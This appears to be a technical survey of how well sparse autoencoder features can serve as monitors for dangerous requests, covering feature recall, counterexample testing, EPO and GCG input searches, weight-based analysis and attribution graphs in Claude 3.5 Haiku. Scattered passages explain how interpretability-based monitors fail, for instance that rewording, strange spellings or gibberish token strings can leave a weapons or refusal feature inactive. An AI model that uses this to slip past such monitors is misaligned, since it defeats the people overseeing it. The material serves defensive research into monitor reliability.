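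Tian and colleagues conclude that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity". The 82 features that activated on at most half of the texts written for them make up 6.1% of the well-labelled ones, and the 23 make up 1.7%. "Many" is therefore too strong as a description of the typical well-labelled feature. It is easier to defend as a count, since 82 in a sample of 10,000 implies more than 8,000 such features in the whole dictionary. Someone monitoring 20 well-labelled features could expect about one to miss at least half of the texts it should catch.

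The bigger qualification is that the filters removed 79% of the sample before the test. A feature needed at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens, or about one in every 133,000. A feature for a toxin whose name appears once in five million tokens would almost certainly fail, so the test provides little evidence about the rare subjects that matter most here. A feature also had to activate on at least 90% of its own passages after the researchers shortened them to about 21 tokens. This excludes features that depend on longer context, which might well include a feature for dangerous intent, because a request's purpose may only become clear over several sentences.

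Of the 10,000 features in the sample, 1,265 (13%) have evidence of both a good label and recall above one half. Most of the rest are untested, and we should not assume that they are bad, but there is slight evidence that they would do worse. On a separate collection of smaller dictionaries, average recall was 0.83 before filtering and 0.98 after filtering removed 36% of the features, so the removed features must have averaged roughly 0.55. Part of that gap probably comes from the test itself, since a feature that needs a paragraph of context is unlikely to activate on a short text.

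Recall also fell as dictionaries widened, from averages of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with one million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested, including a nested design meant to prevent the problems that come with width. It remained when they adjusted for how often features activate and when they changed the filter's cut-off. Absorption is one likely cause. Anyone looking for dangerous subjects therefore faces a trade-off, because wide dictionaries are the most likely to have a feature for a rare agent, but their features miss more of the texts they should catch. At any given width, dictionaries that allowed more features to be active at once had better recall.

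### Counterexamples written on purpose

Treating a label as a claim about every text and looking for exceptions is a stricter test than checking it on ordinary text or imitations of ordinary text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues and read each one as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. This result may be too pessimistic for SAE features, since neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

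Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied a similar standard to SAE features that researchers had named by comparing two sets of texts. To find a "reasoning" feature, researchers compare texts that work through a problem step by step with texts that don't, and pick the features that are much more active on the first set. The same procedure could find a "dangerous request" feature by comparing dangerous and harmless prompts. The risk is that a feature chosen this way responds to some other difference between the sets, such as the frequent use of "wait" and "let me" in step-by-step reasoning.

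Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest contrast in each of 22 configurations (combinations of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts). They inserted a few of the tokens that activate each feature most strongly into ordinary web text and measured the change in the feature's activation. Between 45% and 90% of the features in a configuration became significantly more active. This range includes small effects and uses the insertion method that worked best for each feature, which raises the percentages. In the 14 configurations of their main results, the inserted tokens had a large effect on between 23% and 66% of the features, so a few words can substitute for reasoning in activating many of them.

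They then took up to 20 of the remaining features per configuration, 248 in all, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to each feature's label. They gave it the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts, and it proposed what the feature actually detects. It then wrote texts that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the activating texts to change the wording but keep the reasoning. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's value rose above half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the value stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce at least three of each.

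Gemini judged that none of the 248 features was a genuine reasoning feature, and its confidence was high for 236 of them. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of a textbook problem. They activated on text with this wording or style even when it contained no reasoning, and did not activate on reasoning written without it.

These results show that counterexamples exist but don't measure how common they are. A feature that correctly tracked reasoning in 99 of every 100 ordinary texts could still fail this test, because a few counterexamples are enough. Gemini could also check each attempt against the feature's actual activation, which someone outside the company running a model normally can't do. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a model represents reasoning across many features together. But a claim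 of "high assurance" about weapons advice should meet this strict standard. The false negatives are especially relevant because they show that rewording a text can remove nearly all of a feature's activation without changing the text's meaning.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect features to follow surface cues. It models the activations on a reasoning text as a cue that is always the same plus a part that varies with the wording:

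$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is a random vector of average size about 1, spread evenly over many other directions. Assume the dictionary is perfect and has a feature for each of these directions. The sparsity penalty still shrinks each feature's value by $\lambda/2$, and any value smaller than that becomes zero. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the cut-off is 0.1. The cue's feature keeps a value of 0.9. If the varying part is spread over 400 directions, its typical value along each is 0.05, so about 95% of those features are zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound which implies that all 400 features together recover at most 5% of the varying part, measured by its squared size. With 100 directions, the limit would be 48%.

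The model is a simplification offered as motivation, not as a description of how SAEs train, but it suggests which labels to trust least. Harmful intent can be worded in countless ways, so a feature labeled "harmful request" may respond only to a few stock phrases common in such requests. A subject such as biological weapons is partly defined by its characteristic vocabulary, so a feature that responded to this vocabulary would fit its label better. It could still miss a request that avoided the usual terms.

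### Labels taken from the feature itself

The most common proposal for improving labels is to test and revise them, as Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi did with their near-miss sentences. This can fix labels that are too broad or wrong. Two biosecurity features in the work on CRISP, a method for removing knowledge from a model, appear to have such labels. Revising a label doesn't help when the feature itself fails to activate on texts that it should activate on.

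In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to label features without using activating texts. They start with a feature's decoder direction, which is the direction the feature adds when the SAE reconstructs the activations. They add this direction to a language model's activations while the model processes a fixed prompt asking for an explanation. The added direction is about a fifth as long as those activations. They retrain the layers after that point so that the model outputs a label for the feature. The trained model can then label a new feature without a search through a large body of text.

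The training and test labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, with unreliable labels filtered out. The best version was built on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and trained on 48,000 labels. On three sets of unseen features, its output matched the Neuronpedia label 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of the time, according to a judging model. The same model without the training matched less than 3% of the time. A small model given directions from a late layer matched as little as 3.9% of the time.

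The 80.5% agreement came from 200 features near the front of a nested dictionary, the part that training prioritizes. For features drawn from the whole dictionary, which are more likely to include the rare subjects of interest here, agreement was only slightly above half. Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, because the Neuronpedia labels come from top-activating texts and can be wrong. A verbalizer that copied every label, including the mistakes, would score 100%, and correcting the mistakes would lower its score.

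The method may be able to label concepts that have no feature of their own. When Meng and colleagues added two directions at once, one for river names and one for overflowing, the method produced the label "river overflow". If a model represents a rare toxin only as a combination of other features, that concept might conceivably be labeled the same way, although someone would first have to know which features to combine.

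The method is limited in principle as a way to predict activations, because it uses the decoder direction. That direction describes what a feature contributes once it is active, which can differ from what the encoder responds to when it determines which texts activate the feature. With absorption, for example, the decoder direction of a feature for a particular nerve agent also contains the general idea of chemical weapons. A label based on that direction might mention chemical weapons, even though the feature stays inactive on every text about a different agent.

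Meng and colleagues did not measure how well their labels predict activations, but some of their examples suggest how to test this. Neuronpedia's label for one feature is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the verbalizer's is "forever". In its top examples, the feature always activates most strongly on the word "forever". This favours the narrower label, but these examples include only the strongest activations. Running a few dozen sentences containing "eternal" or "enduring" through the model would show which label predicts better.

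## Can inputs that activate a feature be found by searching for them?

Searching has found inputs that activate most of the features researchers have tried. Search programs often find texts that activate a feature more strongly than anything in a large sample of ordinary text, and some of these texts show that the feature's label is wrong. But researchers have mostly tested fairly common features, and a failed search is weak evidence that no activating input exists.

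### Why text is harder to optimise than images

The idea comes from work on image models, where researchers call it feature visualisation. An image is a grid of numbers that can each change by a tiny amount. A program can start from noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the feature's value (the gradient), adjust all the pixels to raise that value, and repeat. The result is often noisy or has harsh contrast, so researchers add penalties that favour smooth images.

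*Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why searching for inputs is useful. The dataset images that most strongly activated one unit of an image model suggested that the unit responded to clouds against a sky. An image optimised to activate the unit showed that it responded to fluffy things in general, including ropes.

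Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because there is no token a small step from "cat" towards "dog". A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which a program can adjust smoothly. But the adjusted numbers usually don't match any real token, and replacing them with the nearest real one can lose much of the feature's activation. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) attributes this partly to the mismatch between continuous optimisation and discrete tokens.

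Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers first developed to attack models' safety training, uses real tokens throughout. It uses the gradient to estimate how each possible swap of one token for another would change the target value, then tests a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the best. One backward pass through the model gives estimates for every single-token swap, about 600,000 for a text of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. However, fluent sentences are a tiny fraction of all token sequences, so a search for activation alone usually produces gibberish.

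### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, addressed the gibberish problem with Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which rewards a text for being fluent as well as for activating the feature. EPO tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big)$$

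Here $t$ is a text of $n$ tokens and $f(t)$ is the feature's value on it. The cross-entropy $H$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model $m$ assigns to the next token given the previous tokens, so predictable text has a low average cross-entropy. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search weighs fluency against activation.

The best weight varies from feature to feature, so EPO uses several at once and keeps one text for each. Each round has three steps:

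1. For every text, use the gradient of the whole objective to pick the most promising replacement tokens at each position (512 per position in the main experiments).
2. Make 32 new versions of each text, each with one token swapped, and run them through the model to get their true activation and fluency.
3. For each value of $\lambda$, keep the new version with the highest score.

Thompson and colleagues used eight weights and 300 rounds, so each search scored about 77,000 texts and took around 200 seconds on one graphics processor. The search often got stuck, so every 30 rounds they discarded all but one of the texts.

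Here is one round of the search, using a made-up feature for bicycles, two weights and three new versions of the text. In this example, every word is one token and the current text is "She rode the old horse".

| Text | Activation | Average cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She rode the old horse (current) | 1.0 | 3.5 | −0.75 | −13.0 |
| She rode the old bicycle | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.15 | −9.8 |
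| She rode the old velodrome | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.25 | −15.0 |
| She rode derailleur old horse | 6.0 | 7.5 | 2.25 | −24.0 |

EPO keeps "velodrome" with the low weight and "bicycle" with the high weight, and starts the next round from both. "Derailleur" activates the feature more than "bicycle" does, but it makes the sentence so implausible that EPO doesn't keep it with either weight.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, print the objective as a loss, which a search would try to make as small as possible:

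$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The sign before the fluency term is wrong. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so minimising this loss would favour implausible text. In the bicycle example with $\lambda = 4$, minimising it would select the "derailleur" sentence. With a minus sign before the fluency term, the loss would be the negative of Thompson and colleagues' objective. The error is probably a misprint, since Graham and colleagues state that a higher $\lambda$ gives more fluent text.

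Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on single neurons in Pythia 12B, an open research model. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also turned up misspellings such as "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if" that would be hard to find in a dataset. Among texts of ordinary fluency, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest from 500 million tokens of text. Below an activation of about 5, many unrelated texts also activated the neuron.

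EPO's advantage over searching a dataset shrinks when the texts have to be fluent. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues tried to match the model's activations to random directions. EPO gave the best matches when any text was allowed, but scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text gave slightly better matches when they excluded EPO's less fluent texts.

### Results on sparse autoencoder features

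Shabalin and colleagues applied EPO to SAE features in GPT-2 Small and an early Gemma model. For GPT-2, they found texts that activated features more strongly than anything in a sample of about three million tokens. For Gemma, they had interpreted one feature as representing prohibition, but the texts the search found for it were mostly about meetings.

An SAE feature is zero on most texts, and when it is zero, the gradient can't be used to tell which swap would help. In the Gemma experiments, Shabalin and colleagues instead maximised the match between the model's activations and the feature's decoder direction. This match varies even when the feature is inactive, but a text can score well on it without activating the feature.

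ContextBench is a larger test with 715 tasks, of which 205 ask for a fluent text that activates a given SAE feature as strongly as possible. Graham and colleagues chose the features by hand from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, sorting them into low, medium and high on three properties:

- density, the share of tokens that activate the feature;
- vocabulary diversity, which is low for a feature that responds to a single word and high for one that responds to many related words;
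- locality, meaning whether the feature activates sharply on one token or across a whole passage, as a feature for French text might.

They included at least two features for each of the 27 combinations and left out features that activate on more than 2% of tokens or on fewer than one in 100,000. A feature for the made-up toxin that occurs once in five million tokens would therefore not have qualified.

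Graham and colleagues compared EPO and GCG with two new versions of EPO, and they report detailed results for 102 Gemma features. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o periodically proposes new texts based on those found so far. In EPO-Inpainting, a second language model rewrites the text around the tokens that activate the feature most. They also gave GPT-4o each feature's label and strongest dataset examples and asked it to write activating texts without any search.

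| Method | Share of features on which it beat the dataset examples | Average activation (dataset maximum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 3.8 |
| EPO | 96% | 3.1 |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 3.6 |
| GCG | 69% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17% | 0.45 |

The percentages are more trustworthy than the averages because they compare two methods on the same feature, which avoids problems with the scale. The scale is wrong for at least one feature, since one dataset example scored 35 when the dataset maximum should be 1. The new versions improved on EPO only modestly. EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60% of features and EPO-Assist on 57%, and the second figure could be due to chance.

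These results count only texts with an average cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range that Graham and colleagues chose to match human writing. The upper limit is generous, since at 9 the model gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and Thompson and colleagues treated texts below 6 as reasonably ordinary. Most of GCG's output still fell outside the range. GPT-4o wrote fluently but seldom matched the strongest dataset examples, although its average of 0.45 suggests that many of its texts activated the feature.

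Search gained least on features that respond to a single word and on those that activate sharply on one token. One likely reason is that a dataset already contains plenty of strong examples, for instance when a feature responds only to the word "off". Search gained most on features with a varied vocabulary, where it can combine related words that rarely occur together.

EPO also corrected some labels. One feature's label had misled GPT-4o, but EPO's texts showed that the feature responds mainly to the number "1". Dataset examples suggested that another feature responds to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

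### Different starting points and different swaps

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, in *ADAPT* (February 2026), studied why these searches get stuck. When they ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the dataset maximum. Starting from text written by a language model led to a stronger activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

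The gradient estimates were also noisy. Among the swaps that GCG tried, those with the best estimates were hardly more likely to improve the activation than those ranked much lower, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large improvements. Many good swaps that the language model suggested had poor gradient estimates.

The search method ADAPT starts by building many short texts, adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeping the texts that activate the feature most. It then swaps tokens, choosing some replacements using gradients and others because the model assigns them high probability. It divides the texts into three groups and selects the best within each, so that minor variations on one early high-scoring text don't replace all the others.

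Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, selected for variety on the same three properties as in ContextBench. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, a search without gradients, on 84.0%. They also compared each method with dataset search by checking where its result would rank among the feature's 15 strongest dataset examples. By this measure, ADAPT succeeded on many features where GCG failed, and the reverse was rare. ADAPT did not beat the dataset on every feature, and activating inputs can be very hard to find for features that activate on only one or a few tokens.

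GCG beat EPO on 63% of features in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, but EPO beat GCG on 92% in ContextBench. The results probably differ mainly because ContextBench rejected text outside its fluency range, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. Which method is better depends on whether strange texts matter.

Fluency may not matter much if the goal is only to understand a feature. Three raters judged how clearly the texts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change their ratings, while ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than GCG's. GCG's texts also tended to be clearer when they activated the feature more strongly (a correlation of 0.65). One rater was an author, although the raters saw the texts in random order. Fluent texts are more informative for predicting what ordinary users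 will write. But a person trying to get past a monitor can send any string of tokens, so a safety test should not exclude gibberish.

Computing time limits how widely these methods can be used. One scan of a dataset records every feature, whereas each feature needs its own search. Cardoso and colleagues' searches on Gemma 2 2B took about 80 seconds each. At that speed, one graphics processor would need about 86 years to search for all 34 million features in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Claude is much slower to run than Gemma. Search is therefore more practical for a short list of features already of interest, such as those related to weapons.

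### What a search can prove

A successful search proves that an activating input exists, and anyone with the same model and dictionary can run the text to check the feature's value. One such text can refute the claim that a feature activates only on its named concept, but someone has to read the text and judge whether it expresses the concept. Word-insertion tests by Ma and colleagues refuted this claim for many "reasoning" features, which responded to wording instead.

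The text that activates a feature most strongly may not be typical of what the feature does. EPO found "ie example, if" because combining several cues raises the activation, but the cues will mostly appear one at a time. A monitor must also handle texts near its threshold, which a search for the maximum misses.

A hit also doesn't show how common activating inputs are. Because the search looks for unusual successes, finding one in 77,000 attempts does not imply a rate of one in 77,000. Making the texts fluent doesn't solve this because, as Shabalin and colleagues point out, maximising fluency finds peaks in the distribution of text rather than sampling from it. A particular 12-token text with an ordinary cross-entropy of 4 nats per token has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so it will almost certainly never recur. A forecast depends on the combined probability of all the texts that would activate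 the feature, and one example gives almost no information about that probability.

Failed searches are harder to interpret. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron, changing only the random starting text, the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Someone who had done only the worst run would have badly underestimated how strongly the neuron can activate. Repeating the search helps when each run has a fair chance of success, but much less when the feature needs a particular combination of tokens and gives no signal until all of them are present. In ContextBench's tasks on model behaviour, search mostly failed to recover triggers that researchers had planted.

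The exception is a search that tries every possibility. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can put each token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones activate the feature. If none does, this proves only that no single token activates the feature in that template. A feature that needs a whole sentence of context will not respond to "The" and one more word. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even trying every pair would mean testing around 65 billion inputs.

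Trying single tokens is still a useful first step. For one feature, the initial scan and the usual follow-up scans processed 87.4% fewer tokens than a pass through a dataset, and they sometimes found activating tokens missing from the available dataset examples. Liu and colleagues then used the results to write and revise a description of each feature. They scored each description on whether texts that fit it activated the feature and whether similar texts that didn't fit it left the feature inactive. Across 100 features, the final score was 88.5%, compared with 91.4% when the agent began with dataset examples.

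All these methods search for texts that activate a feature, but the more dangerous error for a monitor is a relevant text that doesn't activate it. Finding such misses requires a search that lowers the activation while preserving the text's meaning. Reversing the sign of $f(t)$ is not enough, because the easiest way to lower a bicycle feature's activation is to remove bicycles from the text. The search also needs a way to judge whether the meaning has been preserved, such as the language model that paraphrased reasoning texts for Ma and colleagues, and its results are only as reliable as those judgments.

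## Can activating inputs be read from the model's weights?

Researchers can list words that probably activate some features by comparing the model's weights with its vocabulary. For most features, including many of the abstract ones in the middle layers, they can at best explain why the feature activated on one text.

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. Together with the encoder, they determine a feature's value on any text. A condition derived from them would therefore cover texts that no dataset contains and no search has found.

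### Matching features to words

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder pattern and its decoder direction with the model's vocabulary. For feature $i$ and token $v$, the two scores are:

$$\mathrm{in}_i(v) = w_i \cdot e_v \qquad\qquad \mathrm{out}_i(v) = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i) \cdot u_v$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder pattern and $e_v$ is the token's embedding. A high input score suggests that the token activates the feature. In the output score, $d_i$ is the decoder direction, $u_v$ is the list of numbers the model uses to score $v$ as a possible next token, and Norm is a rescaling step applied before this scoring. A high output score means that the feature, once active, makes $v$ more likely to come next.

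Take a made-up feature with encoder pattern (1, −0.2) and decoder direction (0.1, 1), in a model that uses the same numbers for a token as input and as output. Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are:

| Token | Its numbers | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| peanut | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| butter | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| engine | (−0.7, −0.4) | −0.62 | −0.47 |

The feature activates on "peanut" and promotes "butter". If the encoder's constant is −0.5, the feature's value on "peanut" is 0.34. This value is accurate only while the activations still resemble the embedding, and every layer adds something to them. In a text about a tiny salary, earlier layers might add (−0.6, 0.2) to the activations for "peanut". The input score would fall to 0.2, so the feature would stay at zero. The comparison is therefore most reliable in the first few layers.

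Liu and Deng counted a feature as matching the vocabulary if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. These measures have no natural cut-offs, so Liu and Deng used the median in one chosen layer. The ranges below show how the result changes when the cut-offs move from the 75th percentile (strict) to the 25th (lenient).

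| Model | Features matching input tokens | Range | Features matching output tokens | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.7% | 2.7–48.8% | 24.0% | 9.9–50.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.2% | 4.5–44.9% | 25.6% | 10.0–50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 3.2–12.5% | 20.8% | 6.9–33.4% |

The ranges are so wide that the figure of "about a quarter" depends largely on the chosen cut-offs. The pattern across layers is more stable. In Llama, many features match input tokens in the earliest layers, but almost none do after the first third of the model. In both Gemma models, matches are common near the beginning and the end and rarer in the middle. The scarcity of matches in middle layers is discouraging for dangerous subjects, since the biological-weapons feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a middle layer. The spelling requirement also favours features for variants of a single word, so a weapons feature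 with "warfare", "pathogen" and "arsenal" among its top tokens might fail it.

The evidence for the output scores is good. Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 matching features in each of 16 layers and measured the change in the score of each feature's top output token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, and even a change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves the token's odds. Ablating a non-matching feature with a decoder direction of similar length changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.13.

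The input scores matter more for predicting activations, but they have had no such test. As Liu and Deng point out, setting a feature to zero can't show what activates it. As an independent check, they asked a language model whether a feature's top five tokens shared a meaning. Its answers agreed closely with their method, but they showed it only features that had clearly passed or clearly failed. Tokens can also share a meaning without activating the feature in real text. Running the listed tokens through the model being studied, in varied sentences, would test the prediction directly.

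### Features that match no token

Some features affect how the model moves information between tokens, which it does through attention. At each token, the model compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from each token up to that point, and copies more information from tokens whose keys match better. Each attention layer has several heads that do this separately. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the weights that produce queries and keys in the next layer, which shows how the feature would change the matching.

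They then simulated a competition for attention among all the features in the dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gave more than 95% of its attention to just ten features. In Gemma 2 2B, 39.5% of features met this definition, compared with 53.8% in Gemma 2 9B and 9.8% in Llama. The simulation is artificial, since only a small fraction of a dictionary is active on any real token, but ablation supported the results. Depending on the layer, removing a query specialist typically changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature.

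A feature like this can have a definite function even if it matches no token on the input or output side. Its weights show what it does once active, but not which texts activate it. Its activation may depend on information that attention has brought from earlier words, which a comparison with single embeddings can't detect.

### Tracing one activation backwards

Attribution graphs can trace a feature's activation back through several layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model from October 2024. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

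Besides attention layers, a language model has layers called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The researchers trained a substitute for Haiku's MLPs, built from 30 million features. An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in the model, whereas these features imitate the computation that an MLP performs. The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt they add an error term that makes up the difference. They also record how much attention each token paid to the others on that prompt and treat those amounts as fixed. The total input to a feature $t$ is then a simple sum:

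$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the value of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. Token embeddings and error terms also contribute to the sum. Feature $t$ activates if $h_t$ exceeds its threshold. The attribution graph shows the largest contributions as arrows.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". Another path led directly from the Dallas features to "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California,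 the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more broadly by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to make the graphs a useful source of hypotheses, but predictions got much worse for effects many layers later.

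Three kinds of gap remain in the graphs:

- Error terms have no explanation. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost everything on the scrambled words was error. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the features related to refusal had got their input.
- The graphs do not explain attention. On a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active after the "(B)" in the question. It did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct.
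- Inactive features do not appear. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress. When the model invents an answer, the explanation may be that one of these features failed to activate.

All three matter for dangerous requests. A person trying to avoid detection may use strange spelling, and the feature that should have activated may be missing from the graph.

### Why one graph is not a rule

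An attribution graph explains why a feature activated on one prompt. A rule has to predict whether the feature will activate on every prompt, including those where attention moves information differently. Suppose a chemical weapons feature has a threshold of 1. It receives input from a military feature on the current word and, through attention, from a toxin feature on an earlier word.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
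|---|---|---|
| Value of the toxin feature | 2 | 2 |
| Share of attention on that word | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Input through attention | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Input from the military feature | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.5 (active) | 0.7 (inactive) |

The graph for prompt A would correctly show both sources, but it would not establish that the feature activates whenever the toxin and military features do. In prompt B, those two features are active but the feature is not, because another word attracts most of the attention. Ameisen and colleagues also held attention at its original values in their intervention experiments, so those experiments do not show when attention would change.

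A path may involve different features from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, because each feature for saying "during" covered only some of the contexts. They often group similar features by hand to make a graph readable, but a group made for one prompt may be incomplete for another.

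Some connections between features are the same on every prompt. If feature $s$ affects feature $t$ directly, without attention, the strength of the connection is a fixed number:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot w_t$$

The sum covers the directions that $s$ adds at each layer $\ell$ before $t$, and $w_t$ is the encoder pattern of $t$. These fixed weights can show which features feed into a general one. For example, Haiku's features for harmful requests receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But Ameisen and colleagues found that the weights are usually hard to interpret. Because millions of features share the same activations, two features can have a strong connection by accident even if they are never active together.

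To remove such accidental connections, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly $s$ is active when $t$ is. A weight of 5 between features that never activate together becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if $s$ averages 4 when $t$ is active. The corrected list was much easier to interpret, but it depended on the sampled texts as well as the weights. A prompt designed to get past a monitor might activate an unusual combination of features whose connection the correction had removed. The correction also misses cases where one feature reliably prevents another from activating, because those two are rarely active together.

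Fixed weights worked best on addition, where the researchers could check every input. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most connections among these features made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for results ending in 5. But when the researchers had only dataset examples, they had mislabelled some features, including a "6 plus 9" feature that they thought detected any result ending in 5. They expected such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

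Addition also gives a small example of a rule that can be proved without testing any input. Suppose a feature activates when its total input exceeds a threshold, and that total is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. If the feature activates on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also activate on 1+3 or 2+4. The two pairs of sums contain the same numbers in the same positions, so each pair has the same combined input. If both sums in the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one in the second must too. So no feature of this kind can detect "the answer is 5" in a single step. A condition for a weapons feature would need this sort of certainty, but the proof depends on knowing exactly how the inputs combine.

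### Rules that include attention

Attention can follow general rules. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, many models predict "Sally" next. An attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction. In an informal note from July 2025, Chris Olah of Anthropic described the underlying rule in terms of features. When the current token is X, for any token X, the model attends to a token that followed an earlier X and predicts that token again.

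Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to extract such rules automatically from GPT-2 Small. They trained a separate SAE on the output of every attention head and expressed each feature's value in terms of features that enter the head:

$$g_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, V_k\Big), \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, A_{q,k}\Big)$$

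Here $a_{t,i}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $i$. $V_k$ measures how much an input feature $k$ raises or lowers the output feature $g$, and $A_{q,k}$ measures how strongly a feature $q$ on the current token directs attention to $k$. Both come from the weights. If $V_k$ and $A_{q,k}$ are both high, $g$ follows a skip-gram rule, activating when $k$ appears and $q$ comes later. For example, one feature in the first layer activated on "then" when "If" had come earlier.

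If $A_{q,k}$ is high but $V_k$ is negative, $k$ draws attention away from other tokens and lowers the feature's value, which gives an absence rule. One feature activated on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless the text also contained "twitter". Suppose, as an invented example, that the attention scores on "com" are 2 for "://", 3 for "twitter" and 0 for each of eight other tokens, and that the corresponding values of $V_k$ are 1, −0.5 and 0. The token "twitter" then gets the most attention and lowers the feature's value.

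| Earlier text | Attention on "://" | Attention on "twitter" | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "://" once | 0.48 | none | 0.48 |
| "://" once, with "twitter" | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0 |
| "://" three times, with "twitter" | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

In the bottom row, repetition reactivates the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this kind of condition a counting rule and found a few real examples, including a feature whose value tended to be higher when "games" appeared several times.

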